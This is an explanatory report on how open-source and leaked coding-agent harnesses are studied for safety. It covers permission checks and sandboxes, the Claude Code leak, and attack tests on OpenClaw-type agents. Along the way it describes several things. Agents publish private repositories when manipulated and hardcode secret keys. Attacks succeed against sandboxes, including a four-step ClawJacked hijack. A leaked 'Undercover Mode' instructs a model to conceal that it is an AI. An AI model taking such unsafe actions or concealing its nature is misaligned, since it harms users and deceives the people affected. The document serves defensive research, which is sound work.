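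That result is sensible for someone who wants to retrain a model, but much less helpful to someone choosing an agent for a study of permission prompts, because they can rewrite Codex's prompts freely. A better scale for agents would rate the harness, model, extensions and hosted service separately.

It would also need a separate mark for safety evidence, because published code is no substitute for test results. According to its Index entry, Codex starts in a read-only mode and asks before every edit or command until the user marks a folder as trusted, which anyone can check in the source. But to learn how often the model proposes deleting the wrong file, or how often a tired user approves it, somebody has to run the agent many times and publish the results. Anthropic publishes tests of agentic misuse for the model in Claude Code, but outsiders have no licensed source they can use to check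 its description of the harness. For Codex, they have both a safety report and the harness code, though OpenAI can still change the model behind it.

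## Studies that read the source code

Suppose a tester gives an agent 1,000 tasks and it never deletes a file it shouldn't. The harness may have a rule against such deletions, or the model may never have tried one. Someone with the source code can look for the rule, check whether it is on by default and work out which commands would get past it.

Source code is also the best place to find out what a sandbox covers, what hidden instructions the model receives and what data leaves the user's machine. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode lets an agent do almost anything inside the user's project without asking. Its code uses the word "sandbox" for a separate working copy of the project, which isolates nothing. Pi's code imitates Claude Code's headers, tool names and opening instructions so that people can use Pi with a Claude subscription, although Anthropic banned such connections in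 February. OpenClaw searches its memory of past conversations using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), which it gets from OpenAI by default. Someone who uses OpenClaw with another company's model might not expect OpenAI to receive parts of those conversations.

Source code can also explain results that researchers get by observing an agent's runs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites a study of three agents in which failed runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones. Researchers can't tell from the recordings alone whether an agent with short runs searches efficiently or just has a low step limit.

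### Thirteen open-source agents

Rombaut began with 22 candidates and kept 13 that do coding work, have readable source in a public repository and differ enough in design. They include Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Aider. Claude Code didn't qualify because Anthropic hadn't published its source.

Rombaut studied one exact version of each agent, since several were changing while he worked. For each, he traced the main loop through the code and filled in the same form, recording separately what the code did, how he classified it, and the file and line that supported this. Readers can therefore check any entry against the same code. He tried the form on Aider and OpenHands first and added categories where it missed something. The final taxonomy has 12 dimensions, such as which tools the model has, where its commands run and what the agent remembers between sessions. He worked alone, using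 language models to help him navigate the code, and checked their output against the source.

Of the differences between the agents, who chooses the next step probably matters most for safety. In Aider, the user chooses the files, and the model has no tools to call. The model proposes edits, and Aider checks them and prompts it for corrections. Agentless, a research system, calls the model at set points in a fixed series of scripts. In nine of the 13 agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the model chooses each action, so a permission check must cover much more.

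The number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, but this count is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Every agent that lets the model choose its actions can read, search, edit and run code, and mini-SWE-agent does all of this through a single command line. Removing tools is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent still has an unrestricted command line.

Eleven of the 13 agents combine several basic kinds of loop. For example, a harness may run a test-and-repair loop inside a larger loop in which the model picks actions. So two agents that a conceptual survey classes as "planning" agents can work very differently. Rombaut ran no performance tests, because existing scores mix the effects of the model and the harness, but experimenters can use his dimensions to decide which features to hold constant.

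### How eleven harnesses check a command

Barbaste and colleagues studied six of the agents Rombaut studied and five others, including Claude Code, whose source they read from a circulated copy. Rombaut's taxonomy includes two of the model companies' own harnesses, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, although Barbaste and colleagues write that it excludes such harnesses. They also examined permission rules, whereas Rombaut looked only at where commands run.

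Rombaut lists isolation among the features on which agent designs converge, while Barbaste and colleagues found wide differences in safety. Differences in the samples may partly explain this contrast. Seven of Rombaut's agents exist mainly to solve benchmark tasks automatically, for which containers are convenient. Most of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied are programs that people run on their own machines.

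The table gives the findings of Barbaste and colleagues for the July 2026 releases and for the March copy of Claude Code.

| Harness | Isolation for the commands it runs | Main checks before a command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Written rules, hooks, a reviewing model |
| Gemini CLI | Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Four modes, from read-only planning to approving everything |
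| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Several risk analysers, with the highest rating deciding |
| mini-SWE-agent | Optional containers or sandbox | Optional confirmation by the user |
| Claude Code (March) | Optional sandbox | Hooks, a classifying model, the user |
| Hermes | None on the user's own machine, containers optional | Fixed blocklist, patterns for dangerous commands, optional reviewing model |
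| Mistral Vibe | None | Permissions by tool, command and file |
| OpenCode | None | Rules that allow most actions inside the project |
| Pi | None without extensions | None for single commands without extensions |
| Aider | None | Optional confirmation by the user |
| OpenClaw | None | Access rights for each connection, approval for some actions |

If the model proposes a command that deletes a folder inside the user's project, the March copy of Claude Code first sends it to any hooks that the user or their company has set up, which can block it. Next, a model classifies the command. If that doesn't decide whether the command may run, Claude Code asks the user. A sub-agent working in the background can't open a dialog, so Claude Code refuses any of its commands that would need the user's approval. Claude Code also counts refusals, and after a certain number it goes back to asking the user.

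Codex CLI first checks a command against written rules that allow it, forbid it or require approval. Rules can include examples of commands they should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these when it loads the file, which catches some mistakes before the agent starts work. Hooks can then block the command. If the command needs approval, a separate model session called Guardian reviews the exact action against a written policy, and Codex treats a late or garbled verdict as a refusal. The last layer is the operating system's sandbox, which limits the folders a command can change and can cut off its network access. Codex keeps the `.git` folder, which holds the project's saved history, read-only even when the agent may write to everything around it, so a sandboxed command could delete the files around it but not the history from which the user might restore them.

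OpenCode works out which files the command would affect. Because the folder is inside the project, the default rule allows the deletion without asking the user. OpenCode prompts the user only in a few cases, such as when a command affects files outside the project, when the agent tries to read `.env` files (which often contain passwords), or when the agent keeps repeating itself. It has no list of dangerous commands and no model to judge them. However, it takes a snapshot of the project at each step, so the user can restore an earlier version. Its permanent approvals are also narrow, so a user can approve all `git commit` commands without approving everything else Git can do.

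Claude Code's design relies more on the user's attention, while Codex's relies more on containing damage and OpenCode's on undoing it. Undoing can restore a deleted folder but can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger. Researchers can't tell from the code alone which design prevents the most harm, because that also depends on what users approve and which commands the model proposes.

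Hermes has a mode, nicknamed YOLO, that approves everything except twelve patterns of catastrophic command. Hermes reads the YOLO setting only once, when it starts, so that malicious instructions can't switch it on later. But if the user chooses to run commands in a container, Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands entirely, unless the container has access to a folder on the user's machine. This could easily mislead a tester, because a careful researcher would naturally choose a container for a risky experiment and would then be testing Hermes with those checks off.

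Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose. They argue in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and that they can't protect users from malicious instructions in the project files an agent reads. They are at least candid about this, and a user who reads the documentation knows to run Pi in a container.

In the April edition of their study, Barbaste and colleagues noticed that the two largest harnesses, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. They suspected that large projects naturally develop such protection. In July they added Hermes and OpenCode, which have about 642,000 and 578,000 lines of code but no operating-system isolation. They therefore now regard a sandbox as a choice by the developers.

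### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code's source code leaked on 31 March 2026. The leak was a kind of natural experiment, because outsiders gained access to the source while the product and the company stayed the same.

Claude Code's source became public through an ordinary packaging mistake. Developers usually compress JavaScript before they distribute it and keep a *source map*, a file that links the compressed code to the original, so that they can trace errors. Anthropic left the source map in version 2.1.88 of the package it published, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found it and posted about it on X. The archive held about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, and people copied it to GitHub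 within hours.

Anthropic told the press that the source code leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The company said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked and that it was taking steps to prevent a repeat. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version had been similarly exposed in February 2025.

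Readers quickly found things that Anthropic hadn't announced. The code contained finished features that were still switched off, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. It also contained a component called "Undercover Mode", for use when Claude Code contributes to public open-source projects. According to InfoQ, this component instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or the fact that it is an AI. The maintainers of those projects have good reason to want to know about this instruction, and they could hardly infer it from the contributions.

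Within days of the Claude Code leak, outsiders reported a flaw in how the tool checked permissions. This fits the argument that more readers find more mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the outsiders needed the leak to find the flaw. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the compressed code had been in the package all along, with the prompts in plain text. The leak added the original names, comments and file structure, which make the half a million lines of code far easier to follow. That may help attackers too, although InfoQ gives no example of an attack that used the leaked code.

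Criminals circulated malware posing as the leaked source code, which put people looking for it at risk. The official package was also unsafe for a few hours that day, for an unrelated reason. Someone had published malicious versions of axios, a programming library that Claude Code depends on, and anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during that time may have received them.

### Copyright notices and a rewrite

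Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice late on the day of the leak. According to Ars Technica, the notice named one repository containing the leaked code and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. GitHub said it did so because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

Many of the repositories taken down did not contain the leaked code. The repository named in the notice belonged to the same network of forks as Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. According to Analytics Insight, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the takedown had therefore "reached more repositories than intended". One developer lost a fork that contained only his edit to a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) and no leaked code, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. Anthropic withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96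 forks, and GitHub restored the rest.

GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of mistake in 2014, when *A Better DMCA Process* announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and report each fork separately. But GitHub disabled a whole network of 15 repositories in response to an earlier Anthropic notice, partly because people were still forking the original (GitHub, 2025). A research group that publishes its experiment as a fork on GitHub should probably keep a second copy somewhere else, because it could lose the fork without having done anything wrong.

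The takedown notices couldn't remove the leaked code from the internet. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, reports that copies went to decentralised platforms that don't respond to such notices. It also identifies Sigrid Jin as the developer who, within hours, started the rewrite that became Claw Code.

The project describes itself as a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one group writes a description of what the original program does, and a second group that has never seen the code writes a new program from that description. This makes it easier to show that the second group copied only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Barbaste and colleagues describe Claw Code as derived from the exposed source, and a rewrite that one developer starts within hours doesn't sound much like this procedure. Calling it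 "clean-room" wouldn't by itself settle a copyright dispute. This matters to researchers who build on Claw Code because it has an open licence, since its developers can license only material they have the rights to.

### Leaked code as evidence

The leaked code came with no licence, so a university team that downloads the archive makes a copy without permission. Some countries might allow this under a research or fair use exception, but the team would need legal advice before relying on one. The blog post's theory that Anthropic may not own the code is untested and a poor basis for a research project.

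A paper that describes a weakness in the leaked permission checks could help attackers before users have updated, so the research team should report the weakness to Anthropic first, as it would with any other product. The team should also consider whether it needs the leaked code, because tests of the official program can answer many of the same questions and other people can repeat them lawfully.

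A study of leaked code is much harder to repeat than one of public code. Barbaste and colleagues call their analysis of Claude Code the weakest part of their study in this respect. Anyone can download the exact versions of the other ten harnesses from their public histories, but a reader would have to find an unofficial copy of Claude Code and trust that nobody had altered it. They suggest checking their claims against Anthropic's public development kit and the behaviour of the released program, which would work for some claims but not for those about code that rarely runs.

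The copy also goes out of date quickly. Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206 by July, and nobody outside Anthropic has the source of the later version. For comparison, Codex CLI grew from about 621,000 lines to 1.12 million between the April and July editions of the study, and gained the Guardian reviewer. If Claude Code changed half as much, the March copy is probably not a reliable guide to what its users now run. Anyone citing the three-step permission check should therefore give the date of the copy.

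An open-source release avoids most of these problems. The leak suggests that people will read a popular harness's code when they can, but it can't show how well Anthropic would have maintained an open Claude Code.

### What isn't in the code

Readers can make mistakes even with a complete and lawful copy of the code. Barbaste and colleagues had to correct several claims from their April edition, including one that described Codex's rules as a plain settings file when the rules were written in a small programming language. They now separate counts of tools and features, which go out of date within weeks, from findings about a program's basic structure, which have lasted better. They also leave out line numbers because the programs change so fast, which makes their claims harder to check than Rombaut's.

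An agent's source code doesn't show everything that controls it. OpenAI sends Codex CLI its instructions for each model from a server and can change them without releasing a new version of the program. Two researchers who run identical copies of the code a month apart could therefore give the model different instructions. Mistral also uses a server to test alternative prompts for its harness. Unfinished features can be controlled by switches, so a reader can find a feature in the code without knowing who has it turned on.

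Harness code doesn't show how the model will behave, and harnesses increasingly use models in their safety checks. In OpenHands, one analyser has the agent rate the risk of each action it proposes. Anyone can read the instructions for that rating, but researchers have to run the model to find out how often it rates a dangerous command as safe.

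## Experiments that change the framework

Comparisons of agent behavior are clearest when only one part of the agent changes. If a team keeps the model fixed and swaps the harness, it can attribute any consistent difference in behavior to the harness. To do this, the team needs to be able to install the exact versions it wants, and the model needs to stay the same throughout the experiment.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

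People who use coding agents often complain that an update has made their agent worse, and they usually blame the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harness could be responsible. They connected 35 successive releases of Qwen Code to the same open-weights model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server. Each release attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per task, for 3,500 runs in total. The 50 tasks had roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full set of 500. A task counted as solved only if the repaired program passed all its tests.

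The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with an average of 30.5% and no statistically significant trend. One of the earliest releases was among the best.

Token use did rise, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The average number of tool calls per task ranged from 6.9 to 14.3 and also tended to rise. Token use grew partly because the opening prompt was about 8% longer and the agent took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, so a longer prompt and extra turns multiply each other's effect. Failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones, probably because the model kept editing and testing without making progress.

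Later releases may have improved even though the study found no significant improvement. The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance alone typically moves a release's score by about 2.5 percentage points. The range from 23% to 39% is probably too wide to be all chance, but the study could have missed a gain of two or three points. The ten-minute limit may also have counted against later releases, because they take more turns. A stronger model might cope better with long prompts or make better use of new features.

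Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the changes in each release into ten parts of the harness to see which went with better or worse results. Two parts looked risky. One was the code that formats requests to the model and interprets its replies. When changes to it were mostly additions, the release tended to solve fewer tasks than the one before. The other was the code that manages context, where additions went with higher token use. Fixes to security code went with lower token use and fewer tool calls, with no sign of fewer tasks solved, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to tighten an agent's permissions. But most of these correlations are between 0.2 and 0.4 after allowing for the size of the release, so they are better treated as hints about where to test.

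Qwen Code had more than 300 unit tests as well as larger ones, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found none that measured how well the agent did on coding tasks or how many tokens it used. This is the most worrying finding for safety, because large increases in token use passed every automated check, and a change that made the model propose more dangerous commands could presumably pass in the same way. Qwen Code also released about ten versions a week, counting previews, and most command-line coding agents either update themselves or press their users to upgrade, so a safety result without a version number may describe a program that few people still run.

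This experiment relied on the freedom to run old versions and read their source, though the researchers didn't modify any of them. It also depended on a change Alibaba made to its fork of Gemini CLI. Version 0.0.10 added support for models on a user's own server, which is why the series starts there. With a hosted model, the provider could have updated the model halfway through, and nobody could have separated the effect of the update from that of the harness. The experiment probably used more than a billion tokens, so a hosted model might have been too expensive anyway. The researchers excluded Claude Code because its public repository contains issue reports rather than the full source. Even if they had run its old packages, they couldn't have traced a bad release to a particular part of the code.

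Harness changes can help a great deal when someone measures their effect. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and others in which software automatically rewrote a harness based on records of the agent's runs. It started with a harness whose only tool was a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The improved harness also worked with other families of models. Most of the gain came from new tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, while changes to the system prompt alone didn't help. Researchers can only run an experiment like this if they can change every part of the harness, and the settings in a closed product allow far less.

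### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A much larger harness effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives an AI system unfamiliar games without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level compares the system's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

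level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 therefore scores 25% on that level. Random trial and error earns very little.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also returns the model's earlier reasoning to it with each request, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse its previous work. A model that has to rely on notes may forget why an idea failed and use up actions trying it again.

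The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness.

Some news outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with its own harness, which also kept the model's reasoning and condensed old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra is clearly the better player in either case, but comparing scores from different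 harnesses makes the improvement look much larger.

ARC Prize replaced the harness while the model stayed closed. Anyone with API access can do the same and decide which notes an open harness keeps and how it summarises them, but they can't read the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's service preserves or change how the model uses it. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, responding to OpenAI's July result for Sol, said general-purpose settings are fair if the vendor didn't develop them for the benchmark and every API user can have them. By that standard, outsiders can also get the better result, as long as the vendor keeps offering the feature and their harness supports it.

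This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a university group tests whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, using a simple open harness that discards the model's reasoning after each step. The group may conclude that the model usually loses track, even though a customer could get an agent that doesn't by turning on two settings. Preserving hidden reasoning also makes the agent harder to study, because the researcher's records lack part of what influences its next action.

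An open harness may make up for the missing context management. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from an official score of 30.16% to 99.95%, with every level completed. The team's figure is comparable with the official one only if both came from the same games. A harness can also be fitted too closely to a particular test. In an earlier experiment with Duke University, The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Before relying on a harness that does well on known tasks, evaluators should try it on tasks its developers haven't seen.

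### Unsafe behaviour in OpenHands

Neither of these experiments measured safety, which requires tasks where an agent can take harmful actions without causing real harm. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) provides 356 such tasks, built on top of OpenHands. The agent gets a real command line, files, Python and a web browser inside a container. The websites are local copies of services such as GitLab, where programmers store code, so if the agent publishes a confidential file, it doesn't reach the public.

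The researchers were free to change the harness, so they added a tool that lets the agent exchange messages with simulated colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate it. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so. Other tasks involve no malicious person. In one of these, GPT-4o put a secret access key directly into a program's code, which completed the job but would expose the key to anyone who could read the code.

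To score each run, a script checked the final state of the files and websites for actual harm. A second model, GPT-4.1, read the record of the run and counted unsafe attempts, including those that failed. The unsafe rates in the table cover only runs in which the agent reached the risky part of the task.

| Model in OpenHands | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Harm found by the script | Runs that failed before the risky part |
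|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

GPT-4.1, the judging model, rated Claude Sonnet 4 the safest and o3-mini the least safe. But the script found harm most often with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because more capable models more often complete what they attempt. A developer who looked only at attempts could think a new model was safer when it was doing more harm.

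Many runs ended early, often because the agent couldn't log in to a website or download a file. With those runs included, o3-mini behaved unsafely in about 41% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 30%. Better models will get past more of these obstacles, so their unsafe rate over all tasks could rise even if their judgement stays the same.

GPT-4.1 was also a lenient judge. Two experts reviewed 100 runs by GPT-4o and rated about 72% of them unsafe, while GPT-4.1 flagged only 36%. It often missed cases in which the agent did something harmful without first saying it would. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

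Refusing malicious requests didn't make a model careful with ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks with a malicious user, but in almost 86% of those where the user meant well and nobody else was involved. Users in the second group are the ones an approval prompt should protect. However, the study varied the model and kept OpenHands the same, so we can't tell from it how much harm another harness would have prevented. Vijayvargiya and colleagues published their code and tasks, so it would be fairly easy to find out. Someone could run the same tasks with and without one of OpenHands' risk analysers, preferably on newer models, since the seven tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

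### Defences borrowed from operating systems

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compared different harnesses in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They argue that a harness should treat its model as an operating system treats a user. The system can't guarantee that the user will act sensibly, so it limits what the user's programs can access. A harness should likewise enforce its rules even when someone has manipulated the model.

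The tests covered four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine, connect to messaging accounts and accept third-party skills, which can include both programs and instructions. OpenClaw has the most features. IronClaw is a smaller version designed for security, Nanobot is deliberately minimal, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The attacker could send the agent messages or get it to use a malicious skill, but had no direct access to the machine.

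Pirch and colleagues installed each agent on a virtual machine and restored it to the same clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded which files and network addresses the agent accessed, so they didn't have to trust the agent's account of its actions. They ran 16 kinds of attack, up to three times each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Some attacks didn't apply to every agent.

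| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Successes among the five attacks on the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 |

Sandboxing gave the clearest benefit. All five attacks on protected files, passwords and settings worked against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, while Nanobot stopped all five. Network filtering also helped. Only NemoClaw prevented the agent from visiting an arbitrary web address. IronClaw benefited from having fewer features for an attacker to abuse.

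These agents differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one defence. Comparing OpenClaw with NemoClaw comes closest to a controlled comparison, because NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw without changing its code. The wrapper stopped five of the 16 attacks, four of them aimed at the sandbox. The other 11 still worked, which suggests that a restricted container protects the machine much better than it protects the information the agent handles inside it.

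None of the four agents could stop an attacker from getting another user's private data or making the agent message a stranger. Such agents typically put material from different people and tools into the same context, and a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate it. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each task only the information it needs and checking outgoing messages with rules outside the model. They didn't build or test these defences.

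The researchers used the freedom to run exact versions and, once, to change the code, when they fixed a set-up bug in NemoClaw in their own fork instead of waiting for Nvidia. They otherwise kept close to the default settings, but switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends. A user who skips that step gets less protection than the table shows. Access to the source also helped explain some results. For instance, OpenClaw advertised a security audit, but the audit's code recognised only one way of writing a command it was supposed to flag.

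Pirch and colleagues used an open-weights Qwen model for the main tests and repeated them for OpenClaw and IronClaw with models from Google and OpenAI. They conclude that the choice of model hardly affects many of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this, since seven attacks worked with Qwen and six with GPT-5.5, but on OpenClaw the number fell from 16 to five. The researchers hadn't adapted most of the attacks to the new models, which a determined attacker would have done. Still, a cautious model seems to make a large difference when the harness offers little protection, and much less when the harness already blocks the simpler attacks. Test results for OpenClaw with one model therefore don't reliably predict its results with another.

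### Open tools for testing agents

Researchers don't have to build all of this equipment themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute develops Inspect, an MIT-licensed toolkit for evaluating models and agents. A researcher supplies the tasks, an agent and a scoring method. Inspect runs the agent in a sandbox and records each step in detail. Because the researcher can publish the whole test as code, another group can rerun it with a different harness or find out why a score looks odd.

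Petri, which Anthropic released under the MIT licence in October 2025, automates the search for bad behaviour. One model plays the user and makes up the tool results, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation. Researchers can quickly try hundreds of situations this way. But simulated tools don't exercise a real harness's permission rules or sandbox, so Petri mainly tests the model. To study whether Codex CLI blocks a dangerous command, researchers need to run Codex CLI itself.

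Promptfoo is an open-core tool that companies use to test applications, including agents, for weaknesses such as prompt injection. Its core is under the MIT licence, and it has a paid enterprise edition. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring the company behind Promptfoo. People may reasonably hesitate to judge OpenAI's products with a tool that OpenAI owns, but they can read how the open core scores a test and fork it if they don't like a later change. They can do neither with a vendor's private test suite.

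### From open harnesses to closed products

Results from an open harness, such as OpenHands with an added messaging tool or a 2025 release of Qwen Code, may not hold for the closed products that most people use. Changing the harness made a large difference in the experiments above. The same Qwen model fell for every attack in OpenClaw but for only seven in IronClaw, and Astra's score rose by 37 points when ARC Prize changed what it could remember.

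METR published a more reassuring comparison in February 2026. It measured the length of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in Claude Code and GPT-5 could complete in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own simpler harnesses. Neither vendor's harness did significantly better. So a simple research harness can give a fair estimate of ability on some tasks, even though one badly underestimates Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But METR measured ability, and two harnesses that perform equally well on that measure could still differ greatly in how many harmful commands they let through. Claude Code was also the only closed harness in the comparison.

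Neither safety study tested a closed harness. Pirch and colleagues left out hosted and managed coding assistants partly because vendors control those environments more tightly, which is a good reason not to apply their success rates to Claude Code. If a model in OpenHands tends to put secret keys into code, it may well do so in another harness, because the mistake comes mostly from the model's judgement. The share of such mistakes that reaches a public repository should transfer less well, because it depends much more on the harness's rules and on whether anyone reads its prompts.

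A research team can check how far its own result transfers to a closed-source product without access to the source. The university team that studied permission prompts could run 200 of its 10,000 tasks in Claude Code, with the same Claude model it used in its open harness, and log each proposed command through hooks. If the model proposed harmful commands about as often in both, the team could be more confident that this part of its result applies to Claude Code's users, though the team still couldn't test its improved permission prompt there.

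## Vulnerability reports and audits of OpenClaw

If publishing an agent's code makes the agent safer, the effect should be visible in OpenClaw, because probably more people looked for flaws in it in 2026 than in any other open agent. Peter Steinberger began it as an experiment and released it in November 2025. It went through several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, and became popular in late January after a post on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and OpenClaw became a foundation with OpenAI's support. By then it had 200,000 GitHub stars and 3,400 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision), as Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. The code is under the MIT licence, so anyone can read, run and change it.

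### How OpenClaw turns messages into commands

OpenClaw's central part is the *gateway*, a program that runs on the user's machine and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills and the list of permitted tools, and sends them to a model. The model can then run commands on the machine, by default through Pi, the small harness that comes without a sandbox.

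OpenClaw is designed to run commands that its owner sends in messages. Most programs should not do this, and a web shop's server that ran a command sent by a stranger would have a critical flaw. Deciding whether something is a vulnerability in OpenClaw therefore requires establishing who sent the message and what that person was entitled to do.

### 1,309 reports in 111 days

Steinberger published the project's security figures in an OpenClaw post, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. They cover the security advisories filed on GitHub from 10 January to 30 April 2026. The last column and the percentages are calculated from his numbers.

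| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published as real | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

People filed about 12 reports a day, and the maintainers accepted about five of them. They were less than a third as likely to accept a report marked critical as any other report.

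Each report takes time to handle, even when it is wrong, and most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs. Somebody has to reproduce the problem and read the relevant code, and if the flaw is real, write a fix, release it and tell users. Steinberger wrote that this was annoying five times a year and that "fifteen times a day breaks the process". If rejecting an invalid report takes an hour on average, the 746 invalid ones took about 93 eight-hour days, more than the 79 weekdays in the period.

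Steinberger blames the incentives to report flaws. Researchers can list an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on their CVs, and OpenClaw is famous. AI tools have also made plausible reports easy to write. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after receiving too many that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

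Many of the reports on OpenClaw described its normal operation as a flaw, such as the agent running commands or plugins executing code. The project therefore wrote `SECURITY.md`, which sets out who is trusted and which behaviour is intended. Its basic assumption is one trusted person per agent. If an owner lets strangers talk to the agent, the strangers share its access to tools, and the project doesn't count that as a vulnerability.

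This makes sorting quicker, but the 57% then depends on a definition the maintainers chose. Under a stricter definition that required an agent to protect its owner from other people in a group chat, some of the 746 might have counted as real flaws. Outsiders can't re-sort them, because GitHub doesn't make rejected reports public.

### Finding and fixing individual flaws

Some of the accepted reports describe serious flaws in the core program. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) explains one that the company Oasis Security found, which an attacker could exploit in four steps.

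1. The user visits a malicious web page while OpenClaw is running.
2. A script on the page connects to the gateway, which accepts connections from the user's own machine.
3. The script guesses passwords until one works, because the gateway doesn't limit attempts from that machine.
4. It registers itself as a trusted device. The gateway normally asks the user about new devices but approves local ones automatically.

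The attacker then controls the agent. OpenClaw released a fix in less than 24 hours.

A tester could have found this flaw by experimenting with the running program, but the source code helped researchers find others. Endor Labs, a security company, traced data through OpenClaw's code from where it enters to where it can do damage, often across several files. It found seven flaws, including one that let outsiders make the gateway send requests to addresses of their choosing. By late February the project had patched six, and it was unclear whether anyone was working on the seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. AISLE, which develops an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, said the system had found 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by mid-February.

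These companies sell security products, and finding a flaw in a famous agent is good advertising, so their claims to be first or fastest deserve some scepticism. But the flaws were real, since the project accepted and fixed them. Outsiders found them without a contract or payment, as supporters of open code say will happen.

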